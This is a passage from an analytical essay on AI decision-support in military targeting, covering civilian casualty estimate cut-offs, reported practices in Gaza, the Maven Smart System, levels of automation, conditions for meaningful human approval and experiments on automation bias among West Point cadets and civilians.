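The estimate also determines who may approve the attack. In the 2015 method, the rules of engagement can set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the expected number of civilian casualties exceeds it, the decision goes to a higher level. With a cut-off of five, an attack with an estimate of two stays with the local commander. An estimate of eight is classed as "high", and the attack goes to a special review for sensitive targets unless someone has delegated the authority to approve it.

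A cut-off for expected civilian deaths determines how senior the officer approving an attack must be, but it doesn't settle whether the attack is lawful. An attack expected to kill two civilians may be excessive if the target is an empty supply lorry, while one expected to kill eight may be lawful if the target is a launcher about to fire on a crowded port. When expected deaths fall below the cut-off, the commander must still weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, but no procedure requires anyone else to review that judgment.

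A cut-off also gives staff a reason to keep the estimate under it. They may find a better weapon, which is the intended result. They may also search harder for evidence that the house is empty than for evidence that it is full, because only evidence that it is empty can save them a review. A log of how often estimates changed just before approval, and in which direction, would help to distinguish between these two responses.

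The Pentagon dropped the civilian casualty cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, argued in Defense Daily that such a figure is critical because without it nothing forces commanders to discuss how many casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. However, more accurate estimates do not ensure that commanders have the discussion she wants before a campaign.

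### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed, so it doesn't account for a guidance failure that sends a bomb into the next street. It also excludes secondary explosions, such as those of rockets stored beside the launcher, because nobody can predict them consistently. The launcher may be fully loaded, so a secondary explosion could be the largest danger to the farmhouse.

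The estimate also leaves out people who happen to pass by, such as the Joint Chiefs' examples of cars on a road and people walking down a street. Analysts should count predictable crowds, such as spectators at a football match, but they don't count a family driving past the farm. This omission matters most when nobody is watching the road in the last minutes before an attack, because someone watching could still call it off.

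When time is short, a forward controller, an observer or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate and pass it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded mode that can increase the risk. They want at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the attack, and they normally don't allow level 4 analysis in the field.

Misidentifying the target is a more serious problem than any of these gaps. The Joint Chiefs note, based on operational experience, that most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentification. An estimate can't reveal this error because it is based on the assumption that the target's recorded identity is correct.

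Suppose a database lists a clinic with 60 people inside as a barracks. The analyst counts civilians in the neighbouring houses but treats everyone in the clinic as a combatant. If the houses are far enough away, the estimate of civilian casualties is zero. Every step of the calculation is correct, but it omits the 60 people in the clinic, and a more accurate bomb would make their deaths more likely.

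Recent images help an analyst catch a mistake only if it is visible from above. A barracks that became a clinic two years ago may look the same in yesterday's image as it did before. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* required images no older than 90 days, or 180 days if nothing suggested a change. Under the 2015 edition, an analyst without an image from the past 90 days is to inform the commander of the added risk.

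### Two buildings with an estimate of eight

If an attack would kill everyone inside a building, the expected number of deaths is 8 both for a family home that always holds 8 people and for a village hall that holds 80 people one time in ten and is otherwise empty (0.1 × 80 = 8). With a cut-off of ten expected deaths, the same commander could approve either attack without a review, although the attack on the hall has a 10 per cent chance of killing 80 people.

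| | Home | Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0% | 90% |
| Chance of 80 deaths | 0% | 10% |
| Expected deaths if someone first checks that the building is empty | No attack | 0 |

The last row matters for the duty to take precautions. Watching the hall could prevent nearly all of the expected harm, while watching the home would prevent none because it is never empty. Even an observer who overlooks one gathering in ten would reduce the expected deaths per attack on the hall from 8 to about 0.9, assuming that the observer never mistakes an empty hall for a full one. An officer who sees only the expected figure of 8 can't tell whether a short delay could prevent most of those deaths or none of them.

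The American worksheet partly solves this problem by having separate columns for day, night and "episodic" use, such as a religious service. In the third column, an analyst could enter 80 people for the hall during a meeting. But this works only if the analyst knows that the hall hosts meetings and the software shows the officer all three figures instead of an average. A display that read "probably empty, one chance in ten of about 80 people" would need little more space than one that read "8".

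### Occupancy and casualty limits in Gaza

In Gaza, the army had to estimate occupancy while much of the population was moving. The intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine about Lavender said that software first estimated how many people had lived in a house before the war, using the size of the building and lists of residents. It then reduced this number by the share of people thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half were thought to have left, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five. The officers said that in earlier operations the army had watched the house to check the number, but that it now skipped this step to save time.

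This method can estimate a neighbourhood's population correctly but still get the number of people in every house wrong. Suppose 100 houses had ten residents each, and half the people have left. Families tend to leave together, so 50 houses may now be empty and 50 full. The estimated total of 500 people is correct, but no house holds the average of five. Some may hold far more than ten if relatives from bombed areas have moved in.

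The errors are worse if the army chooses houses in a way that depends on whether people are there. Alerts from Where's Daddy reportedly had this effect, because they came when a suspect entered his home. A house that a man has just entered at night is unlikely to be one of the 50 empty ones, and his family may well be with him. The average of five would then understate the number of people in the houses the army attacked by half or more. More accurate data on how many people had left the neighbourhood would not fix this error.

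In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) quotes one of the magazine's sources as saying that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two and kill 20 civilians in doing so, "even without special permission". The magazine also reported that at one stage the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and more than 100 for some senior commanders. These accounts come from anonymous officers, and the limits on civilian deaths reportedly changed during the war.

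In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that its procedures require it to assess the expected advantage and harm for each target, and that it does not assess them by category. It said that it bases its estimates of harm on several methods and kinds of intelligence, and that it doesn't attack when the expected harm is excessive.

The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the army could have set a limit for each rank and also assessed each attack below that limit. But if officers approved nearly every attack with a civilian casualty estimate under 20, the limit in effect replaced the individual assessment, and they gave a militant asleep at home the same value as one about to fire a rocket. Records of attacks that commanders rejected despite estimates below the limit would show whether the individual assessment made a difference, but none are public.

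### Dorsey's case against numerical estimates

Besides objecting to high limits and poor data, Dorsey argues that numerical estimates displace the judgement that proportionality requires, even when they are meant only to inform it. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude in the circumstances, with the information available at the time, and the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), she traces the habit of quantifying such matters to the Vietnam War rather than to AI.

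Her first reason is anchoring, the psychological tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If the system estimates eight deaths, a commander who then learns that refugees have arrived may raise the figure only to 10 or 12, even if a fresh estimate would be 30. A casualty limit can also act as an anchor by making every figure below it seem acceptable.

The second reason is that a worksheet counts people in buildings, but civilian harm can also include the loss of a home, a livelihood or a water supply. Under the 2015 American method, an attack that will unavoidably damage a power line carrying civilian electricity still gets a final result of "low" if there are no other civilian concerns, and the casualty figure doesn't include the people who lose their electricity.

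Dorsey also argues that commanders must take every possible precaution before and while they weigh harm against advantage. A cut-off can reverse this order. Once the estimate for the farmhouse is below the limit, nobody is under pressure to ask whether waiting until the morning would reduce it further. She argues that AI makes this worse because it produces more estimates in less time and presents them as optimised solutions, which discourages people from questioning them.

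A small extension of the weapon-assignment formula shows where her argument is strongest. Suppose the launcher has a value of 10 and a bomb has a 0.8 probability of destroying it, so the attack is worth 8 points. The attack is also expected to kill eight civilians. To compare the two, the software needs a point value for each death. At 0.9 it recommends the attack, and at 1.1 it advises against it. No test or intelligence report can supply that value. Whoever enters it makes the proportionality judgement for every attack the software assesses with it, before seeing any of them.

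The psychological part of her argument is less secure. Anchoring is well known, but how strongly it influences trained commanders weighing civilian deaths is an empirical question. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on Israel's reported use of such systems. Permissive limits, poor data and time pressure were reportedly all present together, so that case can't establish how much of the harm came from putting the estimate into numbers.

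### The case for computed estimates

The ICRC, which has a mandate to protect people affected by war, accepts in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that decision-support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if armed forces design and use them appropriately. It notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and that their commanders treat the estimate as one source of information. Software can also help to choose the weapon that does the least harm to civilians.

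The ICRC suggests tools designed to protect civilians. They could recognise and track groups of civilians and alert forces to their presence, or recognise the emblems that mark protected places. Such a tool might detect some of what the American worksheet omits, including the car on the road past the farm. But it would also miss things, and an officer might take the absence of an alert as proof that the road was clear.

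This argument is about what well-designed tools could do, and the ICRC gives no measurement of lives saved. The ICRC also warns about unreliable data in war, faster operations and users who merely approve a machine's output. It agrees with Dorsey on the main legal point, that outputs may inform a judgement but must not replace it. She accepts that such systems can help to protect civilians in some cases. They differ mostly in emphasis, and in how far they expect a busy staff that relies on an estimate to keep treating it as one source among several.

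Another argument for computing estimates is that unaided judgement may be no better. The law refers to the harm that an attack may be expected to cause, so a commander who rejects the software's figure still needs some expectation. One commander may imagine three people inside a farmhouse while another imagines 15 in the same building, and if neither writes a number down, nobody will notice that they disagree. Either may anchor on something less relevant than a population table, such as the outcome of the previous attack.

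When an estimate is written down, other people can check its assumptions. A colleague can object that four people per 1,000 square feet is too low for a village full of refugees, and after the attack someone can compare the estimate with what happened. But everyone who relies on a shared table makes the same errors, as with Maven's detectors.

This argument for written estimates therefore depends on someone comparing them with the harm that followed. According to a passage in Defense Daily, recalibrating the American method would give commanders more freedom to attack where it overestimates casualties, and would remedy the error where it systematically underestimates them. No public study appears to make this comparison for a large set of estimates, so outsiders can't tell which error is more common.

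The comparison would also need many attacks. An attack on the village hall will probably kill nobody, but a rare one will kill 80, so a single result can make a correct estimate of eight look far too high or far too low. Over a thousand attacks on such halls, the average number of deaths would be close to eight if the estimate were correct. That would confirm only the forecast of deaths, and the commander would still have to judge and explain whether eight deaths were excessive for that target.

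## What the officer still decides

When a commander judges whether eight expected deaths are excessive, people or software have already found the target, chosen the weapon and estimated the deaths. An officer must still approve every attack, but that officer may have planned the attack or only glanced at a screen before approving it.

An officer can have any of four roles in targeting. An author makes the plan. A checker accepts or rejects a single proposal. A chooser picks from several options. A supervisor watches a process that runs on its own and intervenes only when something looks wrong.

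In the example of the rocket launcher at the farm, the officer's role depends on how much the software does. An officer who starts from the order to stop the rocket fire, studies the farm and works out an attack is an author. An officer who tests the software's 2 a.m. proposal of a guided bomb against the evidence is a checker. If the software offers a bomb, a drone and artillery, the officer is a chooser. If it will add the launcher to the target list in ten minutes unless someone objects, the officer is a supervisor.

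Officers tend to make different mistakes in each role. Authors overlook options that never occurred to them. Checkers may accept a workable plan because the screen doesn't show a better one. Choosers can compare plans, which makes a weak one easier to spot, but they may pick the best option on the list when waiting a day would be better. A supervisor who is distracted for ten minutes in effect approves the plan by not objecting.

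### How the roles shift in a targeting cell

An intelligence analyst who searches drone video and identifies each object acts as the identification's author. With the Maven Smart System (MSS), the analyst becomes a checker who only reviews the software's labels. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps described the system labeling something a tank and the analyst confirming that it is one. If a unit sent all labels straight to the map and asked analysts only to correct the wrong ones, the analysts would become supervisors.

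Before AI, legal advisers mostly reviewed nominations that other people had written, but they wrote the legal assessment themselves and could add a condition, such as waiting until the family next door has left for work. If software drafts the assessment, the adviser checks a finished text and may never look for the missing condition. If the staff sends the adviser only the attacks that the software flags, the adviser supervises the rest without seeing them. No detailed account of how legal advisers work with MSS appears to be public, so it is unclear how far either change has gone.

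Even before these systems, the officer with engagement authority seldom wrote the plan. Staff brought options, and the officer chose one. The officer still chooses when a system offers a ranked list of aircraft, but only checks the system's work when it offers a single recommendation. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, argues that recent American operations have moved too fast for a person to approve every strike without becoming a bottleneck. At that tempo, it claims, the commander becomes a supervisor who can intervene but can't originate every decision.

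Commanders can still set the objectives and the values the software works with. In the weapon-assignment example, lowering the value of the bridge from 6 to 3 changed the best plan. An officer who sets such values may have more influence over 1,000 strikes than an officer who approves each one, but has to set them before knowing who lives beside any of the targets.

In an interview published as *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson said that people had been present at six points in the decision cycle. With the Maven Smart System (MSS), computers were replacing them at three of these points and making their role supervisory at a fourth, which leaves two unchanged. Her count rests on reporting from 2023 and 2024, so it may be out of date. She also points out that American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, although military leaders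 often promise one. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which human supervision might satisfy.

### Shared decisions before AI

Armed forces had spread targeting decisions over many people and stages before software began to support those decisions. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof made this point in her 2018 article "Lifting the Fog of Targeting" and argued that a debate about the person who releases the weapon therefore misses most of the process. Nadibaidze and colleagues draw on her work when they describe targeting as a process with many stages and actors.

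Commanders were checking other people's work long before AI. Now the analysts and planners who did that work are becoming checkers too. In 2003, a commander could assume that someone had studied a building for some time before nominating it as a target. When software proposes a target, everyone in the chain may be only reviewing it, and each may assume that someone else has looked at the evidence.

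In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl extends shared control to a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the review after its use. On this view, the developer who selected the training images also had a part in the strike on the farm. That is a good reason to examine the developer's choices, but the developer knew nothing about this farm, so someone else still has to judge the attack on it.

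### The levels of automation

Engineers have a standard scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed it in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely used version in 2000. The last column of the table below adds the four roles.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's role |
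|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Author |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooser |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooser |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Checker |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Checker |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Supervisor |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervisor, but only afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Almost none |
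| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Almost none |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | None |

The 2000 paper also divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, so MSS has no single level. The software draws boxes on images without waiting for the user's approval, which is roughly level 7 for analysis. It offers a ranked list of aircraft, which is level 3 for selection. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, once the user gives the order, the software passes it on, which is level 5 for action.

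If the attack itself is at level 6 or above, the system is working as an autonomous weapon. A system that only advises can still have an earlier step at level 6. For example, software might nominate every launcher it finds unless an analyst objects, while an officer must still approve each attack.

The scale leaves out how well the person does their part. An officer who studies a proposal for two hours and one who clicks after three seconds are both at level 5.

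### When an approval is a decision

An officer's approval is a decision only if the officer could have refused for a good reason. That requires information beyond the system's own output, time to use it, the competence to understand it and real power to refuse. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, lists similar requirements for commanders and operators: training, time, authority and institutional support. She warns that without these, human judgement risks becoming a procedure. Her list does not include independent information, and without it an officer who meets all her requirements can still be unable to detect an error.

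Suppose an experienced officer has an hour to consider the launcher and can refuse without any trouble. The screen shows a label, a score of 0.95 and the name of a military depot, but no image, and the officer can't reach anyone who has seen the farm. If the database wrongly lists the farm as a depot, the officer could study the screen for the whole hour without discovering the mistake. A phone call to an observer would help more than another hour. According to another article on The Cove, smaller allies face a related problem because their officers may have to act on a recommendation from a coalition partner's tool.

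Suppose the officer now has access to the drone video, the satellite images and the observer's number, but has only 72 seconds to decide. Opening the records and calling the observer takes four minutes, so the officer approves the attack without seeing the information that would reveal the mistake.

One real case of missing competence involved no AI. Manson told Hendrix about American soldiers in Afghanistan in 2001 who called in a strike with a device whose battery had run out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the target's coordinates with its own, and the strike hit the Americans. The soldiers could have read the wrong coordinates on the device and had every reason to stop the attack, but they apparently didn't know that a restart changed the coordinates. Manson does not mention how hurried they were, so lack of time may also have contributed.

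An officer may also lack the power to refuse. Suppose the officer has found that the farm is not a depot, but only refusals require a written explanation to a general. The system also forwards rejected targets to a colleague, who usually approves them. The officer can click "reject", but the attack will probably happen anyway. B., the Israeli intelligence officer, described similar pressure to +972 Magazine, saying that superiors shouted for more targets.

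By design, the commander can overrule a legal adviser. The adviser's agreement therefore contributes to the decision but can't substitute for the commander's own agreement.

These conditions allow for emergencies. An officer whose soldiers are under fire may have only 30 seconds and one radio report, but the officer still decides, because the report is independent information and the emergency explains the lack of time. How much time and information an approval needs depends on what could go wrong. Approving a strike on a tank in an empty desert may take only a glance, while a house in a town needs much more. A staff that creates its own time pressure by setting an hourly quota doesn't have the same excuse.

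Rules can secure some of this, for instance by setting a minimum time per target. Greipl thinks such limits may help but are unlikely to be enough, partly because users tend to miss errors that fit what they already believe. A high approval rate alone proves little, because the proposals may have been good. An army could test its approvals by including a few nominations it knows are wrong in an exercise and counting how many the officers reject.

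### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps is the source of the claim that about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the project and supplied MSS data, so the researchers had unusual access but were not fully independent of the corps.

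Probasco's study aimed to explain how the corps and its contractors built the software. It does not define "performance" or publish the data behind the comparison, so it doesn't show whether the small team made as few mistakes as the large one. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, with no civilians living nearby. Company engineers worked alongside the soldiers, and it is unclear whether the figure of 20 includes them.

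Even with these doubts, a hundredfold difference is too large to dismiss. Part of it probably comes from connecting databases, which doesn't require AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a smaller gain in an early exercise, where the corps cut the time for a decision from as long as five hours to one hour.

A smaller staff also means fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake. Suppose ten people handle a file, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing that it describes the wrong building. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With two people it is 19 per cent. To match the ten, each of the two would need a 41 per cent chance. They may achieve that if they study the evidence, whereas most of the ten only copied coordinates from one system to another. They are much less likely to do so if they also have to handle more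 files.

### Where 1,000 decisions an hour comes from

The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour started as a goal. Probasco wrote in 2024 that army leaders hoped firing units could make that many high-quality decisions an hour, and she counted dismissing a target as a decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* calls the figure "the ultimate goal", and Vision of Humanity calls it an objective.

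The corps also used the figure to name an exercise, "1,000 decisions an hour." Cogbill described it as a check every 90 days, in which analysts confirm or correct the software's labels so that developers can improve the software. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* mentions one such exercise in June 2023, held to make sure the corps's data was ready. The name could easily lead people to think the corps had reached that rate.

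Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth's figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour is at most the number the software can produce. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of officers deciding on 1,000 targets in an hour.

According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson gave a lower capacity, saying that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day with them. The higher figure is about 208 targets an hour, compared with about 42 strikes an hour on the first day of the war with Iran. The two rates are not directly comparable, because staff may process many targets that nobody attacks.

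If a team of 20 did nothing but check proposals, it could get through 1,000 an hour with each person spending 72 seconds per proposal. If each check took ten minutes, the same 1,000 would take the team 8 hours and 20 minutes. The corps would need about 167 people to finish them within the hour.

The figure of 72 seconds assumes that only one person reviews each proposal. If an analyst, a legal adviser and an engagement authority each reviewed it in turn, each review could last 24 seconds on average. A single engagement authority who had to decide on all 1,000 proposals would have 3.6 seconds for each.

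But a team doesn't have to spend the same time on every proposal. If it dismissed 900 of the 1,000 after 20 seconds each, it would have nine minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. A hasty dismissal may miss a real target, but it doesn't kill anyone at the site. The number of approvals and the time spent on each are therefore more informative than the number of proposals an hour.

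The 72-second figure is not an estimate of what happened in Iran. At the average pace of the first day there, one team of 20 could have spent almost 29 minutes of one person's time on each target struck. This calculation doesn't show how long the real checks took, because many cells worked on the campaign, they also handled targets that they rejected, and they may have approved some of the struck targets weeks before the war.

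The corps doesn't treat all targets alike either. According to the Field Artillery Association's account, the corps could complete its approval process for sensitive targets within two hours using its software. That is fast for a process that may involve several levels of command, but it leaves far more time for judgement than 3.6 seconds.

### What commanders do with the time saved

Software that assembles targeting data faster can lead to much closer scrutiny of each target or many more strikes, depending on what the commander asks for. Drew Cukor estimated that before MSS, analysts working on a target spent 97 of every 100 minutes assembling data and 3 analyzing it. Suppose a target takes 100 minutes and software cuts the 97 minutes to 10. The commander can keep the number of targets the same and give analysts 90 minutes to analyze each one, or keep the analysis at 3 minutes and have them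 handle nearly eight times as many targets.

Supporters of these systems expect better judgement. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, Sergeant Major David Huntington of the Army's V Corps credits systems like Maven with making decisions faster and better. Global Security Review (2026) rejects the claim that officers in the war with Iran approved strikes in seconds without meaningful review, and calls people indispensable to targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

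Cooper's assurance fits both readings of the evidence, because a person can make the final decision in three seconds. Manson accepts that commanders make the final call, but she thinks the process behind it moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. B. told +972 Magazine that he added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval.

In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) studied how advisory software could help supply artillery with ammunition and plan air missions. They write that planners could use the time saved to react faster, or to review plans and explore alternatives. For air missions, software might cut the work of assigning aircraft and crews from 12–18 hours to a few hours, most of which would go to review.

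But they also expect the same software to reduce the number of staff, and they warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time complex judgements still need. Staff cuts can cancel out the time saved. If a planning team of 20 saves half its working hours and the command then moves ten of its members elsewhere, the other ten have no more time for review than before.

Public evidence doesn't show which reading is right for most units, because the favourable accounts contain no error rates and the critical ones rely on interviews. The incentives favour producing more targets. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed MSS at the corps and later led Central Command, judged the developers' progress by how efficient targeting became. The goal was a number of "high-quality" decisions per hour, but speed is much easier to measure than quality, and a commander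 who wants closer scrutiny will have to make sure officers have time for it.

### Losing the skill to check

An officer who only checks plans may gradually lose the ability to make them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automation takes over routine work, which removes the daily practice that kept people skilled, and leaves them the cases it can't handle, which need the most skill.

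Studies in other professions support part of this. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots were still fairly good at controlling the aircraft manually, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

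The Polish doctors are the closer comparison with imagery analysts, because both look for small things in video. But the study was observational, so something other than loss of skill may have contributed to the fall. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite research that links relying on AI tools for mental work with lower scores in critical thinking, but the link could also arise because weaker thinkers rely on the tools more. We can't tell from either finding how quickly a targeting staff would lose its skills.

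Some of the corps's soldiers were sceptical of the software at first, and Cogbill still gave MSS only a "C" in 2024. According to Probasco, operators switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. To do that, they had to be able to recognise a tank without the software's help and be allowed to act on their doubts. They also had developers nearby who could explain a failure, an advantage that many of the more than 100,000 people now using MSS probably lack.

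Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend training and certifying operators and continuously testing the software. The pilot study suggests that operators should also practice the work the software normally does. Analysts could regularly search images without the software's boxes, and planners could work out an attack before seeing the recommended one. This practice takes time, but it would better prepare the staff to continue if an enemy jams or destroys the system.

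## Whether officers trust the advice too much or too little

An officer with enough time, evidence and authority to refuse a bad proposal may still approve it out of trust in the software, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer may also refuse a good proposal out of distrust, which they call algorithm aversion. Press accounts of targets approved in seconds suggest automation bias, but experiments with military participants have found less of it than those accounts imply, and the largest experiment found algorithm aversion instead. However, the experiments were very different from work in a real targeting cell, and some of their figures don't measure what they seem to.

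Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the officer acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that the software labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, the officer fails to act because the software gave no warning. If the no-strike list omits a school, an officer may take the unmarked screen as proof that nothing protected is nearby.

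Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is reliable enough to follow. Like too much trust, it can endanger civilians, because an officer may reject a correct warning that a vehicle is a bus.

Making officers less likely to accept bad advice need not make them more likely to reject good advice, or vice versa. If 10 of 100 proposals are wrong, an officer who approves everything lets through all 10 errors and rejects no good proposals. An officer who distrusts the software and rejects half of its proposals at random lets through 5 errors on average, but also rejects 45 good proposals. A third officer, who checks the proposals against the images, might let through 2 errors and reject 3 good proposals. The third officer does better than the second on both counts because checking separates good advice from bad, while a general trust or distrust of machines does not.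 An analyst can also trust the same software both too much and too little, for instance by trusting a detector in snow, where it performs poorly, and doubting it in the desert, where it performs well.

### The nine-country experiment

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). Participants used a guide to aircraft features to judge whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden.

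Participants answered first and then usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The text described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The main result is that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They think novices are averse to AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the best informed rely on it about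 as much as they should.

The curve alone can't establish this, because it includes every change of answer, whether the change corrected a mistake or created one. The novices changed their answers more often than the best-informed people, even though, according to the theory, the novices are averse and the best-informed are well calibrated. Better support comes from participants who had done badly in practice, among whom the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

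The data for the top of the curve also come from few people. About three quarters of the participants scored below 0.32 on an index of AI background, where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, cadets at West Point, which trains future U.S. Army officers, took the same test. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias using only the easier pictures, which showed enough for participants to work out the right answer.

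The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. A second pair of figures, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex, practice scores and AI background. Both pairs describe the same behaviour, but the first divides by all the easier trials with AI advice, while the second counts only trials in which that advice was wrong. If the advice was wrong about half the time, as the random design implies, halving the number of trials roughly doubles the percentage:

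| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if that was half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted by the model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The larger figures are the useful ones for a commander who wants to know how often staff will catch a mistake. By those figures, cadets followed about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice and civilians followed more than one in six. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 cases, so their true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 12 per cent.

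The civilians were also much worse at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and no hidden features, they identified 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may be a sensible response to not knowing the answer. A large gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

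It is also unclear whether the bias has much to do with machines. Cadets changed their answers after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The adviser's description had a larger effect. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets were well calibrated, which is fair given what the cadets knew. But the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were relying on a description that did not reflect any difference in accuracy. An army that relies on a supplier's test report when buying software could make the same mistake.

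### What the figure for aversion counts

The study also reports that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably include people who had no reason to change their answers, so they may not show that aversion is far more common than automation bias or that West Point's training does nothing to reduce it.

According to the paper, the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, however good the participants were. That would leave roughly 260 trials for the cadets and 780 for the civilians. The totals in the table are twice as large, close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce (about 524 for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians).

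The counts of "aversion", 229 for the cadets and 718 for the civilians, support the same conclusion. If half of the trials carried correct advice, participants would have had to reject it about 90 per cent of the time to produce these counts. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The table would then record their agreement as aversion.

With a rough correction for this, the two groups would differ a great deal. If participants' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the cadets would already have been right in about 199 of their 258 trials with correct advice. In the remaining 59, the cadets would have been wrong and the AI right, and they would have kept the wrong answer in 30, or about half. By the same calculation, the civilians would have kept the wrong answer in 304 of 382 such trials, or about 80 per cent.

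These corrected figures are only an illustration, because the real pictures were harder than the practice ones. Researchers should be able to calculate the true rates from the study's data by separating participants whose first answer was wrong from those whose first answer was right. Until someone publishes those rates, the figure of 44 to 45 per cent does not show how often people reject good advice.

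The correction also affects the results for automation bias, because a participant who was already wrong and received wrong advice had no reason to change either. Among participants who started with the right answer, judging again by the practice scores, cadets abandoned it after wrong advice about 10 per cent of the time and civilians about 35 per cent. The cadets' advantage would then be larger than in the published figures.

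### Other limits of the West Point study

The cadets were taking an introductory course in international relations. They were offered a small bonus in their marks for completing the survey, and fewer than half of those invited did so. They had no command experience and were not tired or under fire. They looked at still pictures of aircraft, a much simpler task than working out whether a building is a depot.

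The test also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. When no advice came, participants gave their answer and moved on, so they never had a chance to mistake the software's silence for a sign that nothing was wrong. In targeting, that silence may be more dangerous than bad advice, because the software gives no warning about a site that is missing from the no-strike list.

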